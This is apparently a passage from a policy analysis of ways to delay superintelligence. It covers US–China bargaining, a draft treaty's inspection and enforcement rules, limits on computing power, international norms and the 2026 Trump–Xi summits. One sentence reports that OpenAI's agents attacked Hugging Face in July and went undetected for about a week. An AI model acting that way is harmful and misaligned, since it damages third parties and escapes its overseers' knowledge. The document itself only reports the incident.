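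A numerical example shows when such a threat could work. Suppose China values racing with its present supply of chips at 40, a fair mutual slowdown at 35, and racing with fewer chips at 25. Without a threat, it keeps racing. With one, it accepts the slowdown if it thinks the chance that Washington will follow through is more than one in three. If China's own factories raised the value of racing without American chips to 33, that chance would have to exceed 71 percent. If the deal left China permanently behind and was worth only 20, no threat of this kind would persuade it.

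The threat therefore works best while China still depends on foreign chips, and it requires Washington to offer something in return. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested using each shipment of Nvidia's H200 chips to China as leverage. But a government can bargain with controls only if it is willing to relax them and has not already done so too early. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes the United States as facing a choice between deals with China and strict enforcement.

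The terms of a deal are also difficult to agree on. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. If the agreement instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment.

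Friedman is right that verification cannot settle who should be ahead. But the United States would give up less than it seems if it would lose its lead to theft and copying anyway, and a deal would be worth more to China than it seems if the alternative was an American superintelligence. Whether there is a deal that both would accept therefore depends on how each expects the race to end. Throttling could also backfire, because if China expected to fall further behind every month, it would have more reason to attack American data centres or blockade Taiwan while it still could.

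### Enforcement

Under the draft treaty, a member country accused of cheating must first explain itself. The executive council can then order an inspection, demand that the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. But the council acts only by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's executive council vote to stop it.

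The treaty also lets any member take "protective actions" against a country that appears to be building superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Members do not need the council's permission, although it reviews the actions afterwards. A suspected country could legally refuse inspectors but could not legally prevent an attack, so an innocent country would have a strong reason to let inspectors in.

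These provisions combine an agreement with MAIM's threat of sabotage, and each could make up for a weakness in the other. The threat gives countries a reason to keep the agreement. Under the agreement, they know where the chips are, what counts as a violation and whom to ask about one. The agreement also gathers chips at a limited number of sites, which Scher and colleagues recommend partly because it would make the chips easier for other countries to disable.

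Suppose the intelligence service in the earlier example, whose alarms about a rival's projects are right only 27 percent of the time, can request an inspection. Guilty countries refuse 80 percent of the time and innocent ones 10 percent. The service's government would attack whenever the chance that an alarm is real exceeded 10 percent. A refusal raises that chance to 75 percent. Acceptance alone, before inspectors have looked inside, lowers it to about 8 percent, so the government would no longer attack.

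The main objection is that enforcement by force brings back the danger of war that the agreement was meant to remove. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but a nuclear-armed country that had decided to cheat would have little reason to keep this promise, and an innocent one would consider the attack unjustified. The draft cites the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but that attack also ended Iran's cooperation with inspectors, so using force can make it impossible to verify compliance.

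Threats of force are more credible against a smaller country than between the United States and China. If both powers wanted to stop the smaller country's project, neither would need to fear that the other would defend it. Between the United States and China, the treaty would probably make false alarms less common, but the danger of a real violation would remain. Critics of the treaty should compare that danger with the danger of a race without inspections, in which frightened governments might attack anyway.

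The draft mentions some penalties that would not require an attack. The United States and China could have switches that permanently shut off each other's chips, or chips could stop working unless several countries regularly renewed their licences. If licences lasted a month, a country that left the treaty would soon lose most of its computing power. But a rival could threaten to disable the chips as blackmail, and a government that planned to cheat would look for ways to remove these controls. Such chips would also take years to develop and build.

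Sanctions alone may be too slow. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The sanctions that followed did not stop its programme.

### Which designs buy months and which buy decades

The delay depends mainly on who has to stop and whether research stops too.

| Approach | Who slows down | Possible delay |
|---|---|---|
| The United States pauses alone | American companies | Six months to a year |
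| Washington throttles China without a deal | Chinese companies | None while the United States leads |
| Both countries only declare large training runs | Nobody | None directly |
| Warning signs and brakes | Developers that trigger them | As long as the brakes hold |
| The United States and China stop, but other countries do not | American and Chinese companies | A couple of years |
| *AI 2040* | Developers in both countries, and eventually elsewhere | Ten years |
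| A global treaty that also limits research | Everyone | Possibly decades |

The figures for the American pause, the two-country halt and the global treaty come largely from Scher and colleagues, who assume that the next-closest developer keeps going and catches up. Their figures cover only the time until someone reaches today's frontier, so superintelligence would take longer. The ten years in *AI 2040* are part of a scenario, and life would still change quickly during them. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a slowdown in which only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

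A fixed limit on computing power weakens every year as algorithms improve. Let R be the number of operations that superintelligence would need with today's algorithms, divided by the number the treaty allows. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, the limit stops preventing superintelligence after this many years:

T = ln R / ln g

If superintelligence needs 10²⁸ operations and the limit is 10²⁴, algorithms would have to become 10,000 times more efficient before anyone could build it within the limit. At the historical rate of improvement, about threefold a year, that would take 8.4 years. If restrictions on research slowed the rate to 1.5-fold a year, it would take 23 years, and at 1.2-fold it would take 50. If superintelligence needs only 10²⁶ operations, these periods are half as long. A limit on computing power can therefore delay superintelligence by years on its own, but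 it can delay it by decades only if algorithms improve much more slowly than they do now.

Governments could instead keep lowering the limit. To offset threefold progress each year, they would have to reduce the largest group of chips allowed to go unmonitored from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. A few years later, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable even if it were possible.

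A single discovery could also remove much of the delay. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed for training by a factor of 7.2. At the usual pace of research, that was worth less than two years of progress. If a treaty had slowed progress to a factor of 1.2 a year, the same discovery would cancel almost 11 years of delay. The treaty also does not restrict new ways of prompting existing models, which could make an old model more capable without any training.

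If an agreement collapsed, developers could suddenly use the chips it had kept out of research. Lifland and colleagues call these chips "dry tinder" and propose "mutually assured compute destruction" to guard against a very fast takeoff. The draft treaty would let its council limit how many new chips factories make each year, so that fewer chips accumulate.

The time it takes to reach an agreement matters as much as how long the agreement lasts. American and Soviet negotiators needed nine years for the START treaty of 1991, which limited long-range nuclear weapons. If superintelligence is two or three years away, governments would have to begin with a cruder agreement. Lifland and colleagues warn that, without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips until inspectors could check what they were doing.

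## International norms and the US–China talks of 2026

Governments may need longer to negotiate a treaty on superintelligence than companies need to build it. A norm, a shared expectation of proper conduct, can influence people before anyone signs a treaty.

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and it usually specifies what they must do and how they can leave. A threat can stop people who see nothing wrong with their actions, as long as they fear the consequences. A norm influences people who want to behave properly, or who want others to think they do. All three can support the same rule, such as the one against building nuclear weapons. Most countries have promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build them, some would risk sanctions or an attack if they tried, and many of their citizens would think it wrong.

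### How a norm could delay superintelligence

Norms work partly through shame. A company that breaks one can lose customers, staff and political support, and a government can lose allies. In the earlier example of a trust dilemma, a state held back only if it was more than 38 percent sure that its rival would too. If shame made racing 10 points worse, that threshold would fall to 25 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same shame would not change the state's choice, because racing is 50 points better whatever the rival does.

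Shame also deters less if a state can race in secret. With a one-in-five chance of discovery, the 10-point penalty for racing shrinks to an average of 2 points. To hold back, the state would then need to be 35 percent sure that its rival would too.

A norm also changes what each side expects of the other, and in a trust dilemma this may matter more than the shame of breaking it. If Chinese officials think an American president would find a dash for superintelligence hard to justify, they have less reason to prepare for one.

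Finally, a norm gives officials and scientists grounds to refuse to take part. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. Google did not renew the contract, but other companies took over the work. Refusal delays a project most when few people have the necessary skills, so it will become less effective as AI does more of the research.

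The best precedent for scientists delaying their own field comes from biology. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the results might be dangerous. No law required this, but researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules, so the norm delayed some experiments by about seven months. It covered a small field in which the leading scientists knew one another, and few of them had investors waiting for a product.

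### Nuclear weapons and Soviet germ weapons

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Fear of retaliation explains much of this restraint, but it explains less well why nuclear powers accepted defeat by opponents that had no nuclear weapons of their own, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes part of the restraint to a "nuclear taboo". In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo, because it kept them from treating nuclear weapons like any others. There were also practical reasons for restraint. In 1967 scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that nuclear weapons would be of little military use in Vietnam.

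The taboo applied to using nuclear weapons and did little to stop countries building them. By 1986 the world had about 70,000.

The Soviet Union secretly broke the norm against germ weapons after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty that bans them but provides no routine inspections. Soviet leaders expanded their weapons programme, hid much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

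The norm had some effect, because Soviet leaders could not openly threaten anyone with weapons they denied having. But it did not stop work on those weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. A norm gives little reassurance if each side assumes the other is secretly breaking it.

A norm against openly releasing superintelligence would be easier to uphold than a norm against developing it, because a release would be public, while outsiders cannot easily tell whether a data centre is doing AI research or serving customers. Germ weapons development is similarly hard to detect because a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant, whereas everyone would know about a nuclear attack within hours.

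### Attempts to build a norm against premature superintelligence

The best-known attempt is a statement that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Its signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely. The proposed prohibition has no end date, whereas in its 2023 letter the institute asked for a pause of six months.

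More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama; and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. This range helps, because people are more likely to accept a norm supported across parties and countries. But the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

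Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill in the US Congress against premature superintelligence. Even a bill that never passes can help establish a norm, because politicians have to take a position on it. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections could improve its chances, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

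The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described in 1998 how a norm typically spreads. Campaigners first persuade a few governments. Once about a third of states have accepted the norm, many others quickly follow, and eventually people take it for granted. The norm against premature superintelligence is still at the first stage. It has gained support inside AI companies, whose leaders ignored the call for a pause in 2023 but said in 2026 that the industry should slow down. However, neither the American nor the Chinese government has accepted it, and their acceptance matters far more than that of a third of the world's states.

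The norm is also hard to apply because nobody has agreed when work on superintelligence begins. A company can sincerely oppose building superintelligence too soon and still train its next model, because it regards that model as a better coding assistant. Without a clearer threshold, the norm might delay only projects that openly aim at superintelligence, and companies could avoid criticism by describing their aims differently.

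### The Washington summit

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In Beijing they agreed to build a "constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, calls the outcome "a mutually useful ambiguity", because Washington presented it as a set of deals and Beijing as a doctrine. The two governments also describe their later talks on AI differently.

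Shortly before the Washington summit, US officials proposed a dialogue through which the United States and China would notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. They raised the idea at a meeting in New York between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). Bessent said the aim was greater transparency between the two leading AI powers.

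Trump did not want the summit to go much further. On the day of the talks, he said that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his name for AI, "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

Xi sounded more interested in cooperation. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he told Trump that the two countries could compete over AI but could "cooperate even more". He wanted them to prevent its misuse together and keep it under human control, but he did not propose slowing its development.

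The governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence (SI)" where the Chinese wrote "AI". The White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese government kept calling it AI.

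The US government's term could cause confusion. If the two countries ever want to discuss AI that far exceeds the best humans, they will need another name for it.

More seriously, nobody has explained what the channel is for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other. For example, it is unclear whether July's attack on Hugging Face would count, since it was an attack by one company's AI on another company. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents were responsible, so the US government could not have reported the cause to China any sooner.

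### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. That Monday the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and *Qiushi* had published its warning about an intelligence explosion.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) makes the clearest claim of progress on limits, but the brief report does not explain what the guardrails are. According to the report, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it.

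The next day Bessent described a more specific agreement in a television interview. He said the presidents had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

China's state news agency, Xinhua, mentioned neither the guardrails nor the military agreement. In its *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks for more coordination against the security risks of AI, and Trump asks for cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. China's foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism either, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China may have agreed to more than it published, but a norm works poorly if one government does not tell its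 own officials and public about it.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | On "SI", by November | On "AI", in November | What it can decide |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | Which incidents count and what to report |
| Guardrails | "Minimum guardrails", in one press report | Not in Xinhua's account | What they are |
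| Military decisions | Humans involved in major actions | Not in Xinhua's account | "Major" and "involved" |
| Rules for developers | Trump opposes global regulation | Xi wants coordination and human control | Any limit on development |

Trump's public position on the danger of AI changed somewhat during the autumn. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By early November he was telling reporters that he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave America far behind China. EconoTimes reported that in Shenzhen he said AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. He added that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle it, according to the same report.

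Xi's statements were more consistent than Trump's. In July he called for shared rules and technical standards, and at both autumn summits he said AI must stay under human control. But neither president has said his country should develop AI more slowly. Trump now acknowledges more danger from AI than he did in September, but he still opposes global rules. As long as he does, Xi can call for them at little risk.

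### What the talks could change

The most useful result would be fewer dangerous misunderstandings. In the spring, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. If American officials received a similar report that a Chinese company had started fully autonomous AI research, they could use the channel to ask about it before anyone ordered sabotage. China might lie, but checking its answer would take time, and that delay would be valuable in a crisis.

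A channel helps only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials might also hesitate to report an accident that made their companies look careless. Lonergan describes the new arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to help rivals communicate and reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

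An agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions could also make war less likely. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version is broader, since it covers other major military operations, but it is vaguer. For example, an officer with ten seconds to approve a list of targets chosen by AI is technically involved. Neither government could easily check the other's command systems to see how much the officer decides.

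These measures would have almost no direct effect on when superintelligence arrives. Lonergan points out that they would not restrain either country's AI development and have no means of enforcement or verification. Bessent separated the military agreement from the competition and said American companies had to keep their lead. The nuclear arms race continued for decades while the nuclear taboo held, and two countries could likewise keep AI out of missile launch decisions and still race to superintelligence.

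The talks could even bring superintelligence slightly sooner. A war or a campaign of sabotage might delay it by destroying data centres and cutting off chip supplies, so a channel that prevented either would also prevent the delay. This is not an argument against the channel, because preventing a war or sabotage would be a good reason to forgo the delay.

AI also advances faster than diplomacy. At the pace METR reported in November, the length of task that AI can handle would almost quadruple between the Beijing summit and the presidents' next planned meeting, in Miami in mid-December. By the time the two sides agree on what counts as an incident, their definition may describe systems that are no longer in use.

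Other countries could influence the date mainly through chips. If Dutch or Taiwanese officials came to believe that nobody should build superintelligence yet, they would have grounds to refuse exports of chips or chipmaking machines to a project trying to build it. The United Nations can draw attention to the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council the day before the Washington talks, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). But the United States and China can each veto any binding limit in the Council.

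### First steps or cheap talk

Supporters of the talks see them as a foundation for later limits. Fudan University wrote after the Beijing summit that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "remain promising", and that the meeting had helped make AI a more practical part of talks between the two governments. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group suggests starting with a subject that is much easier to agree on than AI and chip controls, such as farm trade, because quick results could build trust (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

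In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that the two countries can cooperate on a narrower goal, containing AI-enabled cyberattacks, without trusting each other or slowing down. Both would suffer if an attack spread through software used worldwide. This is a good argument for cooperation on safety, but it gives no reason to expect superintelligence to arrive later.

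The Cold War gives the optimists some support. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and that August they signed the partial ban on nuclear tests. But they did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, and by then the Soviet nuclear arsenal had roughly tripled. If talks on AI took nine years to get from a hotline to limits on development, the limits would probably come too late.

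Sarah Kreps doubts that Washington and Beijing will do much together soon. She told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe, but both have also said how valuable AI is for global competition, which makes "aggressive action together" very difficult. According to Asia Times, some Chinese commentators claimed in the summer that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

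The Shenzhen summit also produced a promise that required no action from the leaders who made it. Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. They did not commit to reducing their arsenals or set a date for talks. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the words but said "We need much more than rhetoric." Russia had endorsed the same sentence in January 2022, and within two months it had invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on higher alert.

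The economist Robert Aumann gave a more general reason for doubt in 1990. In a trust dilemma, a state that plans to race still wants its rival to hold back. In the worked example, it gets −50 if the rival holds back and −160 if the rival races too. A state that plans to race would therefore promise restraint as readily as one that plans to hold back, so the rival learns nothing about the state's plans from the promise.

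In practice, non-binding promises can work better than this suggests. In a 2000 study of laboratory games, the economist Gary Charness found that players who announced their plans before choosing usually cooperated. But those players were risking a few dollars, whereas a government that trusted a false promise about superintelligence might lose its independence.

A promise is more convincing if keeping it would hurt a state that planned to race. For example, China could let American inspectors watch a large training run, or the United States could require its companies to slow down for a few months and let China verify the slowdown. Nothing announced in Washington or Shenzhen went that far. The Miami meeting would be the next opportunity, but the presidents also have to settle tariff cuts there and decide what happens to a trade truce that expires in January.
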